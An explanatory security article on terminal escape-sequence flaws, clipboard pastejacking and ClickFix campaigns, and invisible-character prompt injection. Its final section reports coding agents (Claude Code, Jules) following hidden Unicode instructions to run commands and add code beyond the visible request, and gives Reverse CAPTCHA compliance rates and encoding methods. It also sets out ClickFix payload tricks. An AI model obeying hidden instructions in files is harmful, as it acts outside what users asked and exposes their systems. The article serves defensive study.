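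Solar Designer, a security researcher, wanted programs to filter untrusted text as an additional layer of security, rather than leave the problem to terminals. Even a terminal without risky features has to interpret escape sequences, and its code for doing so may contain mistakes. He was replying to Michal Zalewski, who had linked to a newly reported FreeBSD bug in which displaying certain files on the text console crashed the operating system. Zalewski agreed that the matter deserved a closer look. He suspected that flaws that let an attacker type commands were fairly rare, but he expected many errors in how terminals manage memory.

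Gillmor offered to organize a search of Debian's software if someone had a list of vulnerable terminals or dangerous sequences to test. He could find links and discussion but nothing systematic.

### What had returned by 2023

David Leadbeater searched more systematically in 2022 and 2023, with support from G-Research, a quantitative research company. *The Terminal Escapes* (2023), his account for the company, reports ten CVE entries for flaws that could let an attacker run commands. The flaws affected seven terminals: xterm, iTerm2, mintty, Windows Terminal, ConEmu, rxvt-unicode and SwiftTerm. Each attack also needed a program that printed the attacker's text without filtering it.

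| Terminal | How the text arrived | What the victim did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEmu | In a DNS record, printed by the Windows tool `nslookup` | Looked up the record | Commands ran without a keypress. |
| Windows Terminal | In a message from a program on a Kubernetes server cluster, printed by `kubectl` | Viewed the message and duplicated the terminal's tab | A command ran in the new tab. |
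| iTerm2 | In a web request, printed by Python's simple web server | Left the server running in the terminal | The terminal's answer stopped the server and ran commands in the shell. |
| mintty | In the history of a Git project, passed on by the file viewer `less` | Ran `git log` | Commands ran on the victim's computer. |

Title reporting was back in ConEmu, WezTerm and SwiftTerm. Moore's 2003 example worked unchanged in WezTerm. ConEmu was worse than the terminals Moore had tested because it allowed line breaks in the title, so an attacker could run a command without the user pressing Enter. As of October 2023, ConEmu's developer had fixed the attack that needs no keypress, but an attacker could still trick a user into running a command.

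The iTerm2 flaw repeated one that xterm's developers had fixed in 2008. A program can query a terminal's current settings, and xterm responded to an invalid query by sending back the query's own text. The developers corrected the program but not its documentation, which other terminal authors use as a reference, so iTerm2, mintty and SwiftTerm reproduced the flaw. The original DEC manuals specify no response to an invalid query, and Leadbeater confirmed that a real VT520 terminal did not return the text.

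These results confirm Chazelas's warning about new terminals. They also suggest that the kind of flaw Zalewski considered fairly rare was more common than he thought. He was also right about memory errors. In 2022 another researcher found that a single number in an xterm image could make the program write outside the memory reserved for it.

In most of these cases, a fix in either program would have stopped the attack, but developers often thought the other program was responsible. Microsoft did not consider the missing filter in `nslookup` a vulnerability. The flaw in `kubectl` had been public since 2021 by the time Leadbeater fixed it himself. The mintty attack needed faults in two programs other than Git that Git for Windows installs by default.

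### Git's messages from servers

When someone downloads a project with Git, the server can send progress reports and error messages, which Git prints after the word "remote:". According to *CVE-2024-52005*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, Git did not protect the terminal against escape sequences in these messages. A server could therefore move the cursor back to the first column, write over "remote:" and make its message look like one from the user's own copy of Git.

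The Git security list received a report and proposed fixes in early November 2024. All but one of the reviewers thought the risk of breaking existing uses was too high, and the Git security release of 14 January 2025 did not include the fixes. Schindelin (2025) published them that day in *Sanitize sideband channel messages*. Git for Windows had already included the fixes.

Schindelin's filter copies ordinary characters, tabs and line breaks. It also copies an ESC followed by `[`, any digits and semicolons, and `m`, because servers often colour their messages. It replaces every other control character with the caret form that `cat -v` uses, so a sequence meant to erase the line appears as `^[[K`. Users can choose to let everything through or to block colours too.

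He considered it highly unlikely that colour sequences could hide important information. But the pattern in his January 2025 version also accepts ESC `[8m`, which conceals text, and allows black text on a black background. Moore had suggested both methods for hiding a command. A server can't use these methods to write over "remote:", but it could hide part of its own message, which would matter if the user copied the message.

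Several of Git's developers opposed the filter:

- brian m. carlson wrote that title reporting was, as far as he knew, the only way for displayed text to reach the user's input, and that all major terminals had turned it off. Any other way would be a fault in the terminal. The filter also would not help someone who used `cat`, `curl` or a remote login.
- He also feared that it would damage useful messages. Servers often run other tools on newly uploaded code and send back their output, which may contain progress bars and links.
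- Junio Hamano, who maintains Git, argued that a malicious server could simply send a plain-text instruction to download and run a program, and that some users would obey it.
- Phillip Wood thought the danger of false typing had not existed in terminals released in the previous 20 years, but he agreed that a server should not be able to imitate local messages.

The claims about false typing were too optimistic. Leadbeater had published his findings fifteen months earlier, and the flaws in iTerm2 and mintty did not involve the window title. Hamano's point is true, but a plain-text instruction still has "remote:" in front of it, so a careful reader can see that it comes from the server. A server needs control characters, such as backspaces or an escape sequence, to overwrite that label.

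Schindelin replied in December 2025 that a terminal's responses are often useful. He used one to find out whether his terminal had a dark or a light background. In his view, the fault lies with programs that pass on untrusted sequences, because a terminal cannot distinguish the sequences Git sends on purpose from those it relays for a server. Carlson is right that a terminal should never let displayed text type a command, but a terminal cannot prevent the false label, because it has to carry out the same cursor movements when Git draws its own progress reports. Git can identify which text came from the server, so it has to do this part of the filtering.

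The discussion then turned to which sequences to block. In *Sanitize sideband channel messages*, Steinhardt (2026) called the change a security fix and noted that Git had broken compatibility for security reasons before. In January 2026, Hamano objected to filtering out everything except colours. Some older encodings, for example, use escape sequences to switch between ASCII and Japanese characters. In February he asked for a list of harmful sequences to block instead.

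A list of permitted sequences is safer than a list of blocked ones, because nobody knows every dangerous sequence in every terminal. The Windows Terminal flaw used a sequence that ConEmu's developer had invented, which a blocklist based on standard terminals could easily have omitted. Schindelin kept the permitted list but made it easier to extend. New settings let users allow cursor movements or erasing and set different rules for different servers, so a company can trust messages from its own server without trusting everyone else's.

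In *What's cooking in git.git (May 2026, #02)*, Hamano (2026) announced that he would add the filter to Git's main development version. He held back a final change, which would have let all sequences through until Git 3.0, so that users could try the strict rules and complain if necessary. *Git v2.55.0* (Hamano, 2026) announced the release on 29 June 2026. This version disables most control sequences from servers by default but allows colours.

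A patch in AlmaLinux's collection, *git 2.52 sanitize sideband channel messages.patch* (Schindelin and Pohořelský), adds the filter to Git 2.52 but leaves it off to avoid changing Git's normal behaviour, so users who have the filter aren't protected unless they turn it on. Suppliers disagree about how serious the flaw is. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-52005* (2025) lists a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 but gives the flaw only medium priority. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-52005* rates it moderate because it mainly affects informational messages.

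### Control characters without ESC

A filter that looks only for ESC misses carriage returns, backspaces, and a second set of control characters, U+0080 to U+009F. These are often called 8-bit controls because their codes need all eight bits of a byte. U+009B means the same as ESC followed by `[`, and U+009D the same as ESC followed by `]`. If a terminal obeys 8-bit controls, an attacker can write most of the sequences in this section without ESC.

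Many terminals ignore these characters, but in 2023 Kitty, WezTerm and terminals that use VTE accepted them by default. Filters easily miss them because of UTF-8, which stores U+009B as two bytes:

| Character | Bytes in UTF-8 | Correct treatment |
|---|---|---|
| ESC, U+001B | 1B | Escape |
| The 8-bit control U+009B | C2 9B | Escape |
| The Czech letter ě, U+011B | C4 9B | Leave unchanged |

A filter that tests one byte at a time and recognizes only ASCII control codes misses U+009B, which UTF-8 encodes as the bytes C2 9B. Blocking every 9B byte damages Czech text, so the filter has to decode the bytes into characters before testing the code points. Schindelin's filter reads messages byte by byte, so anyone who relies on it should test it with U+009B as well as ESC.

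The escaped form can also be invalid. Wood noticed that adding 64 to the delete character's code, 127, gives 191, a byte that is not valid UTF-8 by itself. He suggested the usual form, `^?`, instead.

### Viewers, file listings and terminal settings

The surest way to inspect a suspicious file in a terminal is to use a viewer that escapes every control character. With `cat -v`, the disguised shell script would show both commands and a `^H` for each backspace. But `cat -v` also escapes every non-ASCII character, showing é as `M-CM-)`, so it is of little use for reading French or Hebrew.

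The viewer `less` is more comfortable to use but hides more. It follows a convention from printers and treats backspaces as instructions for bold or underlined text. Because `git diff` uses `less` by default, a reader can miss text there too. The `-U` option displays backspaces as `^H`, but it also displays tabs as `^I`, which makes most source code unpleasant to read.

File names need the same care because they can contain almost any character. GNU `ls`, the usual command for listing files on Linux, puts quotation marks around an unusual name and writes ESC as `\033`. Before OpenBSD 7.4, the system's archive program printed raw file names in some error messages. The system's shell also printed them when it listed possible completions of a name, so a user could set off an attack by pressing the Tab key.

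`ls` escapes control characters in file names only when its output goes to a terminal. It sends the names unchanged to another program, which may need them to open the files. The same rule would be a mistake for log messages, because an unfiltered message saved to a file becomes dangerous when someone later displays the file with `cat`. Schindelin's filter is therefore right to escape server messages even when the user redirects them to a file, since no program needs their exact bytes.

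| Defence | Misleading display | Text sent back as typing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping viewer, such as `cat -v` | Prevents it | Prevents it | The user has to suspect the file first. |
| File listing that quotes names | Prevents it for names | Prevents it for names | Other commands may print the same names raw. |
| Filter in the program that prints the text | Prevents most of it | Prevents it if the filter covers 8-bit controls | Each program needs its own filter. |
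| Terminal without risky features | Does not prevent it | Prevents known forms | New terminals can bring old flaws back. |

G-Research recommends that programmers escape every control character except tabs and line breaks. A program that uses colours should add its own colour sequences after escaping the outside text, so that nobody has to decide which sequences in that text are harmless. This approach also suits coding agents that show approval prompts in a terminal.

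Users can reduce the danger of false typing by keeping their terminal up to date and leaving title reporting off. Leadbeater also wrote a public tool that tests a terminal for known flaws, much like the catalogue Gillmor had asked for. Running a second terminal inside the first, with a program such as `screen` or `tmux`, gives less protection than it seems, because both have a sequence that passes text straight through to the outer terminal. `tmux` has turned this off by default since version 3.3.

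## Pasted commands, from clipboard replacement to ClickFix

An attacker can put a command at someone's shell prompt without exploiting a flaw in the terminal if that person will paste it there. Developers routinely paste installation commands from web pages. Early attacks put a different command on the clipboard from the one the visitor had selected. ClickFix pages, which criminals have used since 2024, usually persuade the visitor to paste a command without showing it.

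### What a web page can put on the clipboard

A web page can hide extra text inside a command by using CSS to shrink the text to nothing or move it off the visible page. The text is still in the middle of the command in the page's HTML, so a visitor who selects the command with the mouse and copies it also copies the hidden text.

A script can replace the copied text altogether. Browsers notify a page when the visitor copies something so that an online spreadsheet, for example, can format the copied cells suitably. A malicious script can use the same notification to cancel the normal copy and supply another command. A copy button makes this easier because the visitor does not select any text. *Dont Trust Your Clipboard* (nickstanley574, 2023) gave a harmless demonstration with a button for copying a Docker command. The button's script created a temporary text field containing a different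 command, copied that command and deleted the field.

Developer Dylan Ayrey drew attention to the script method in 2016 and called it pastejacking. SecurityWeek noted that hiding text in a page was already a familiar trick. Security Affairs' *Pastejacking attack relies on your clipboard as an attack vector* quotes Ayrey as saying that the script method differs from hidden text because it can change the clipboard shortly after the visitor's action and can more easily include control characters. Control characters are dangerous in Vim, where ESC ends text entry and the characters after it can act as commands.

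Ayrey's page invited visitors to copy `echo "not evil"`, but the clipboard received `echo "evil"` and a line break. The `echo` command only prints its text. Without special help, a shell cannot tell pasted text from typing, so it treated the line break as the Enter key and ran the command before the user could read it. Boing Boing (2016) describes a version that also covered its tracks:

| Line on the clipboard | Effect |
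|---|---|
| `touch ~/.evil` | Creates an empty file in the user's home folder |
| `clear` | Clears the screen |
| `echo "not evil"` | Waits at the prompt, because no line break follows it |

The user saw the expected command at a clean prompt, after the hidden one had already run.

### How bracketed paste stops the final line break

Boing Boing's writer wanted a terminal that could remove the line breaks from pasted text. Bracketed paste is a better solution, because it keeps them but stops them from acting as the Enter key:

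1. When the shell shows its prompt, it sends the terminal ESC `[?2004h`, which turns the feature on.
2. The user pastes. The terminal sends the shell a start marker, ESC `[200~`, then the text from the clipboard, then an end marker, ESC `[201~`.
3. The shell puts everything between the markers on the command line as text. A line break there only starts a new line.
4. The user reads the text, edits it if necessary, and presses Enter.
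5. The shell turns the feature off with ESC `[?2004l` and runs the command.

In the longer version of Ayrey's demonstration, the user would see all three lines at the prompt before any of them had run.

Both the terminal and the program that receives the text have to support bracketed paste. Zsh has used it since 2015, and Bash has turned it on by default since version 5.1 (December 2020). When someone logs in to an old server, the server's shell receives the paste, so an up-to-date laptop does not help.

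The text on the clipboard may also contain the end marker. The shell would then treat everything after it as typed input, and a line break there would run the command at once, as in 2016. A terminal can prevent this by removing ESC characters from text before pasting it.

Bracketed paste gives people a chance to read a command before it runs. It does not help those who press Enter out of habit or do not understand the command, and ClickFix targets these people.

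### ClickFix

A ClickFix page shows visitors a supposed error or human-verification check and presents pasting a command as the solution. ESET, a Slovak security company, traces the technique to March 2024. Microsoft (2025) reported that campaigns were targeting thousands of devices every day and that people reached the pages through phishing emails, malicious advertisements and compromised websites.

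A typical ClickFix page imitates a "not a robot" check. When the visitor clicks, a script copies a command to the clipboard. The page then displays instructions to press Windows+R, Ctrl+V and Enter. These keys open the Run dialog, a small Windows box for starting programs, paste the command into it and run it. The Run dialog accepts only about 260 characters, so the command usually just downloads a longer script.

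ClickFix needs no lookalike or invisible characters. Ayrey's visitors had chosen a command and expected to see it again at the prompt, but a ClickFix victim isn't expecting a particular command and may mistake the pasted text for a verification code. *You definitely dont want to CopyPaste this FakeCaptcha ecosystem*, a conference paper on the software behind ClickFix pages, describes one of the first large campaigns, from August 2024. The campaign's page contained readable commands for PowerShell, the Windows scripting shell.

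The Run dialog also hides most of a long command, because it shows only a short stretch of a single line. After a paste the cursor is at the end of the text, so the end is what the box displays. An attacker can therefore add harmless text after the command:

| Part of the pasted text | In the box | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A command that downloads and runs a script | Out of view to the left | Runs |
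| A long row of spaces | Mostly out of view | None |
| `# I am not a robot, ID 4821` | Visible | None, because PowerShell treats it as a comment |

In a terminal, the whole command is usually visible, so attackers make it unreadable. HotHardware's *ClickFix Malware Is Going Viral, Infecting PCs And Macs With CAPTCHA Prompts* describes a Mac version that encodes its important part in Base64, the format that GlassWorm's hidden text also used. The user sees every character but cannot tell what the command will do or look it up online. *No Paste for You!* (Wardle, 2026), a study of Apple's defences, uses a harmless 90-character imitation that prints a Base64 string, decodes it and passes the result to Bash.

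Criminals have varied both the pretext for pasting a command and where victims are told to paste it. ThaiCERT's *Warning Issued as ClickFix Attacks Re-emerge Using Fake Windows Update Screens* (2025) describes web pages that fill the screen with a fake Windows Update. SecurityWeek's *ClickFix Attack Uses Windows Terminal to Evade Detection* reports a campaign that directed people to Windows Terminal instead of the Run dialog.

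ESET (2026) describes two further variants. In CrashFix, a fake ad blocker called NexShield waits 60 minutes after installation so that the user does not connect it with the problems that follow. It then shows an error message and offers a command to paste as the fix. In ConsentFix, the victim copies a web address containing a Microsoft sign-in code, rather than a command, and pastes it into the attacker's page. This gives the attacker access to the account without the password.

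### What the figures count

ESET's products detect the false pages under the name HTML/FakeCaptcha. ESET (2025) reported a surge in these detections, Channel Post MEA's *ESET Threat Report Warns of Rising AI-Driven Attacks, NFC Threats* a collapse, and ESET's 2026 report a partial recovery:

| Period | Detections compared with the previous six months |
|---|---|
| December 2024 to May 2025 | Up 517%, to nearly 8% of all attacks that ESET blocked |
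| June to November 2025 | "Nearly vanished" |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Up 108%, but still below the level of early 2025 |

The 108% increase started from a very low base and was not a new record. The figures count detected pages rather than people who pasted a command. ESET believes the technique is more common than the figures indicate, because it detects the later stages of an attack under dozens of other names.

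ESET's breakdown by country is a poor measure of the risk in each one. Japan had 14% of the detections in the 2026 period and Slovakia had 7%, which is why iDNES.cz's *Tři čtvrtiny útoků na Macy v Česku a na Slovensku* calls Slovakia the second most affected country in the world. But Slovakia is ESET's home market and has fewer than six million people, so its share probably reflects how many of them use ESET's products.

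Microsoft's annual report for 2025 named ClickFix the most common way into victims' systems, according to SC Media, a security news site. The figures in the 2026 report come from the intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated between July 2025 and June 2026. Phishing started 23% of them, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). The share that began with social engineering fell from 15% to 7%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*, a news article on the same report. Neither number measures ClickFix, because a ClickFix attack that starts with an email could belong in either category.

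Other sources agree that the technique is widespread, but they don't establish how many people it harms. Palmer (2026) reports in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* that the security company ReliaQuest ranks it first among malware delivery methods. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted a rise in reports in February in its *Week 8* (2026). Group-IB, another security company, has found both ransomware gangs and government-backed groups using it.

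### Macs and false instructions for AI tools

On a Mac, a pasted command can avoid some of the checks macOS runs on downloaded applications, such as verifying the developer's signature. In August, Microsoft (2026) described how criminals had moved from disk images, a common package for Mac applications, to Terminal commands that fetch the malware. In one campaign, according to Infobae's *ClickFix se expande entre usuarios de Windows y Mac* (2026), the page showed the false instructions mainly to visitors who seemed to be using a real Mac, which makes the page harder for automated scanners to recognize.

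SC Media's *New macOS stealer uses social engineering and coercion* (2026) reports that Group-IB counted 100 or more victims of ClickLock, a Mac program, in 33 countries over about two months. ClickLock demands the user's password and can keep closing the browser and other essential programs for up to 83 hours.

The iDNES.cz headline makes the much larger claim that victims themselves started three quarters of the attacks on Macs in Czechia and Slovakia. This appears to rest on the share of one family of password-stealing malware, which made up 78.32% of the attacks ESET caught there. ClickFix pages deliver this malware, but it can also arrive in an ordinary download, so its share doesn't show how many people pasted a command. The sample may also have been only 143 attacks, since every percentage in the article's table matches a whole number out of 143.

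Attackers have also begun to target developers with false instructions for AI tools. ESET uses the name AI-fix for pages that criminals publish on AI companies' services, such as Anthropic's Artifacts, OpenAI's Canvas and Microsoft's Copilot Pages. The browser shows a trustworthy address, and readers may assume an AI system wrote the advice. *Experts warn Claude feature hijacked by hackers to launch major malware campaign* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a similar use of shared chats with Anthropic's Claude.

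ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the security company Cato Networks into Google ads for two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and for Homebrew, a tool for installing software. The ads ran under the names of unrelated businesses, including a nutrition company, and led to fake installation pages with a one-line command.

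Reading the command is a weak defence here, because genuine installation commands for such tools often also download a script and run it immediately. The only visible difference may be the web address.

### Paste warnings

Windows Terminal displays a warning when pasted text contains a line break, according to text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024). The warning helps against Ayrey's attack, but a ClickFix command can avoid triggering it because the victim presses Enter, so the pasted text doesn't need a line break.

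Browsers had a similar problem with their developer consoles, where a pasted script can take over the user's account on the website they have open. Chrome and Firefox block new users from pasting until they type "allow pasting". An attacker can add this step to the instructions, but typing the phrase at least gives the victim a reason to stop.

Apple introduced a warning in macOS 26.4, released in March 2026. It is headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked", explains that scammers often ask people to paste text into Terminal, and offers a "Paste Anyway" button. acodega, in *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, lists five conditions, all of which must hold before it appears:

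- The text comes from one of 74 monitored applications, which include browsers and email and messaging programs.
- The Mac's first setup was more than 24 hours ago.
- The Mac has no developer tools, such as Visual Studio Code or Docker.
- Nobody has opened Terminal in the last 30 days.
- The user has never chosen "Paste Anyway".

Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* confirms that the warning is for people who do not use Terminal regularly. This spares developers false alarms, but it also means that the people most likely to search for Claude Code or Homebrew get no warning. The 30-day rule leaves another gap, because someone who heeds the warning has still opened Terminal and so, by acodega's account, would see no warning if they tried again the next day.

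According to acodega, macOS does not examine the pasted text, and even "hello world" can set off the warning. But Apple's page also describes an alert headed "Malware Detected, Paste Blocked", for commands that contain known malware. *ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit*, a German news report from September 2026, describes macOS blocking a command from a fake HBO Max advertisement. Wardle found that macOS passes the pasted text to its malware protection, along with the names of the source and destination programs. Apple may have added the content check after acodega's tests, or the harmless text in those tests may never have triggered it. Apple mentions no developer exemption from this alert, so it may protect developers too, though only from malware that Apple already recognizes.

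A reader commenting on MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* (2026) suggests that the warning should show the text the user is about to paste. That would help a developer who has copied from a page with hidden text. A novice would learn little from a line of Base64 and would probably get more from Apple's plain explanation of the scam.

Wardle had added a defence similar to Apple's to his free program BlockBlock in February 2026. Apple does not let other companies' security tools receive the paste information its own protection uses, so BlockBlock has to watch for the Command and V keys instead. By Wardle's description, it would miss a paste from the menu.

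### Administrative limits, training and takedowns

An employer can turn off the Run dialog on its Windows computers. HotHardware reports that attackers responded by asking people to open PowerShell from another menu, which administrators can also turn off, though with more effort. Because attackers can switch methods when one is blocked, it is safer to restrict which scripts and programs an ordinary employee's account can run. That limit applies wherever the person pastes the command.

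HotHardware considers training the long-term solution and proposes a simple rule that people who are not developers should basically never do what a website asks of them outside the browser window. Following this rule would stop ordinary ClickFix attacks but not ConsentFix, which takes place entirely in the browser, and developers cannot follow it. HotHardware gives no data on how well training works, and Apple gives none on how many people stop at its warning.

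The steepest fall in ESET's figures came before Apple's warning. It followed an international operation in May 2025 against Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program that ClickFix pages often delivered. Detections of Lumma Stealer dropped by 86% in the next reporting period, when the false pages also nearly disappeared from the figures. The timing suggests that the operation left many of these pages with nothing to deliver, although some criminals may have redesigned their pages so that ESET's software missed them.

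A takedown can also push criminals towards ClickFix. Infobae describes a group that spread fake Microsoft Teams installers signed with fraudulently obtained certificates. Microsoft shut down the certificate supplier in May 2026. The security company BlueVoyant is highly confident that this is why the group switched to ClickFix, which needs no certificate because the victim runs the command.

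## Hidden text that language models read and people do not see

A ClickFix page needs a person to paste and run the attacker's command. An attacker can also plant instructions for a language model in a document or source file, which is called prompt injection. A person who checks the file can see instructions written in ordinary letters, but may miss those written in invisible characters and approve text that differs from what the model receives.

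### Tag characters and tokenizers

Unicode's tag characters suit this purpose because they mirror the ASCII characters at a fixed distance. Adding E0000, in base 16, to a letter's code point gives the matching tag:

| Letter | Code point | Byte in UTF-8 | Matching tag | Tag's bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | U+0063 | 63 | U+E0063 | F3 A0 81 A3 |
| a | U+0061 | 61 | U+E0061 | F3 A0 81 A1 |
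| t | U+0074 | 74 | U+E0074 | F3 A0 81 B4 |

Most fonts and programs draw nothing for the tags, but a language model's tokenizer works on the stored characters. It splits the text into units called tokens and turns each one into a number. Many tokenizers split a rare character into its bytes. The tags for lowercase letters differ only in their last byte, which rises in alphabetical order, and this pattern may help a model match them to letters. According to *Ascii Smuggling*, a page in the manual for garak, a tool that tests language models for weaknesses, some models readily decode such text and others do not.

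vict0ni, in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, demonstrated the effect with a calendar invitation. The calendar showed the title "Meeting", but Google's Gemini assistant told the user that the meeting was optional. Hidden text could also replace the organizer's name and the meeting link in Gemini's account of the event, even if the user had not accepted the invitation.

### Instruction files and requests to coding agents

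Hidden text can do more harm when the model can run commands. Many coding agents load "skills", which are folders with a Markdown file of instructions for a particular kind of task. Developers share these files publicly, and a careful user reads one before installing it. *Scary Agent Skills*, a February 2026 post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, describes a test of that precaution. Rehberger added a line of tag characters to a genuine OpenAI skill about secure programming. The file looked unchanged, but when he used the skill, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code followed the hidden text and ran a command from it.

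Rehberger had set Claude Code to run shell commands without asking him. When he repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code detected the characters and refused every time. He did not know whether Anthropic had made this change on purpose. He also scanned OpenAI's skills and a public collection for the agent OpenClaw, and found invisible characters, most of them parts of emoji, but no sign of hidden instructions.

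Requests can also contain hidden text. In Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* (August 2025), Rehberger gave Google's coding agent Jules a GitHub issue, a page for reporting a bug or requesting a change. The visible text contained a request to add a comment to the program. Jules also added a function and ran the code, following instructions in the hidden text. Its written plan listed the extra steps in ordinary letters, so a person who opened the details could have noticed them, but Jules approved the plan automatically.

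### Reverse CAPTCHA

These demonstrations show that the attack can work but not how often. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured this with 30 trivia questions. Each question contained an instruction, written in invisible characters, to give a particular wrong answer. Graves counted a model as complying if its reply contained only the hidden answer.

The experiment varied three things:

- **Encoding.** One version used tags. The other wrote each letter as eight binary digits, with a zero-width space for 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for 1. A 12-character instruction takes 12 tags or 96 zero-width characters.
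- **Hints.** The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text, gave no hint, named the code points, or explained the decoding in full. A fourth version combined the full explanation with a more aggressive hidden instruction to ignore everything earlier.
- **Tools.** The model either could or could not run Python code.

With a control version of each question without hidden text, this made 270 cases. Graves ran each case at least three times on each of five models, with and without the tool, and graded 8,308 replies. The last two columns below combine the results with and without the tool.

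| Model | Complied without tool | Complied with tool | Zero-width encoding | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The tool makes such a difference because a program can easily decode the hidden text. A model that can run Python writes a few lines that subtract hexadecimal E0000 from each tag character's code, which turns U+E0063 into 63, the code for the letter c. In the other encoding, the program reads eight zero-width characters as the binary number 01100011, which is also hexadecimal 63. The program returns ordinary text, which the model may then follow like any other instruction.

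Without hints, models complied with the hidden text 0 to 11% of the time with the tool and at most 1.1% without it. With both the tool and hints, Opus complied every time when the text was encoded in Unicode tag characters, even if the hint only named the code points, and GPT-5.2 complied about 70% of the time with the zero-width encoding.

An attacker who controls only a document can include a hint in it, although Graves argues that such an attacker cannot supply hints and that the high rates therefore measure what a model can decode when prompted. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, a short visible instruction to decode and run what follows made the attack more reliable. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports a similar benefit in an attack on another agent. However, a reader could notice the visible phrase, and it may influence a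 model less than a hint in the system prompt would, so the real rate for such documents probably lies between the rates with and without hints.

The effect of the aggressive wording is hard to judge because the aggressive instruction always came with full decoding rules, while the overall rates indicate that the polite figure averages all three levels of hint. Sonnet complied more often with the aggressive wording (59.6%) than with the polite versions (43.7%), but this increase may come from the better hints. Opus and GPT-5.2 complied less often with the aggressive wording despite the better hints, so the comparison probably understates how well they resisted it.

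The models scored between 62% and 90% on the control questions. Haiku's score fell from 82% to 62% when it had the tool, which Graves attributes to long replies that the automatic grader failed to match. The grader may also have missed some compliance. A reply that gave both answers counted as partial, so the rates do not show how often a model noticed the hidden text without obeying it. The study tested only five models from two companies, in single exchanges, and newer models have since replaced all five.

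### Models as code reviewers

An earlier experiment examined how deceptive characters affect a model's understanding of code. Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, gave three GPT models 300 JavaScript solutions to programming puzzles, each with a description, and asked whether the code matched. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No". Wen and colleagues then altered 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each solution in one of four ways:

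- They stored the code backwards and used a right-to-left override to restore its order on screen.
- They put a zero-width non-joiner after each character.
- They put an extra letter and a backspace before each character, which hides the letter in software that obeys backspaces.
- They replaced characters with lookalikes.

All three models answered "Yes" every time for the unaltered code. For the altered code, the share of "Yes" answers across the five levels was:

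| Model | Reordered | Invisible | Deleted | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 43.7% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 33.1% | 57.7% | 19.1% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

Wen and colleagues counted only "Yes" as correct, because a person would see the same code as before. By that measure GPT-4o did worst. But they suggest that GPT-4o answered "No" because it detected the special characters, which would be a useful response from a reviewer. This cannot be confirmed from the experiment, since the models could not give reasons. "No" may even have been the better answer, because code stored backwards does not run. The alterations were also cruder than those in Trojan Source. The published procedure does not correct for mirrored brackets, so a reader would probably have noticed the reordered code.

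None of the descriptions was wrong, so a model that always answered "Yes" would have got a perfect score. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model can find a hidden change in what a program does. The newer tests don't show this either, because they measure whether models obey hidden text. They do show a second danger in using a model to review code, which is that the file may contain instructions to the model. A model that can run commands is more useful for investigating a suspicious file, but according to Graves's results, it is also more likely to decode and follow the hidden text.

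Wen and colleagues recommend normalizing the code and removing zero-width characters before the model receives it. In code review, this can reintroduce the problem of checking one string and using another. Suppose a zero-width space splits a comment's end marker, so that the security check below it stays commented out. Cleaning repairs the marker, and the model correctly approves the cleaned code, but the compiler still processes the original file, where the check is disabled. A project should either reject the original or save the cleaned version and use it everywhere. An ordinary scanner can do this more predictably and with less computation than a language model, which is better used to judge what the visible code does.

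### Who filters hidden text, and who declined

Rehberger reported the behaviour to all the major model companies, in most cases before mid-2024. As far as he knew, by August 2025 only OpenAI removed tag characters before they reached its models, so the makers of coding agents based on other models had to filter the characters themselves. He describes another case in Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*.

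| Product | Date of report | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini models | 22 February 2024 | Google accepted the report as a valid bug, but Jules still followed hidden text in August 2025. |
| Windsurf | 30 May 2025 | The company acknowledged the report, and later inquiries led nowhere. |
| Amp, by Sourcegraph | 14 June 2025 | Sourcegraph soon began to clean the input. |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July 2025 | Amazon reported a fix by 8 August and published no advisory. |

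OpenAI's filter may also explain why GPT-5.2 ignored tags in Reverse CAPTCHA, though Graves suggests the tokenizer was the cause. If OpenAI still removes tags before the input reaches the model, that would explain why neither hints nor Python helped. The zero-width encoding evidently did reach the model.

Evidence conflicts on whether Claude removes tags. According to Embrace The Red's understanding, Anthropic did not intend to change how its models treat them. A few weeks later, the security company FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove tags, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not, according to Cyber Security News. Yet the Claude models that Graves used through Anthropic's programming interface decoded tags well. Anthropic may filter tags in some products but not others. Rehberger's February 2026 tests also suggest this, since Claude Code refused the hidden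 text in a skill but the claude.ai website had no such protection for skills. Microsoft had fixed a related flaw in Copilot by August 2024, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024).

FireTail reported its Gemini findings on 18 September 2025, and Google took no action. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a change would not make users less prone to such attacks. A visible calendar entry can also name a false organizer, but a user can compare that entry with other information, whereas Gemini's answer gave no sign that it came from hidden text. Google's reason also does not apply to Jules, which ran code without anyone being tricked into approving it.

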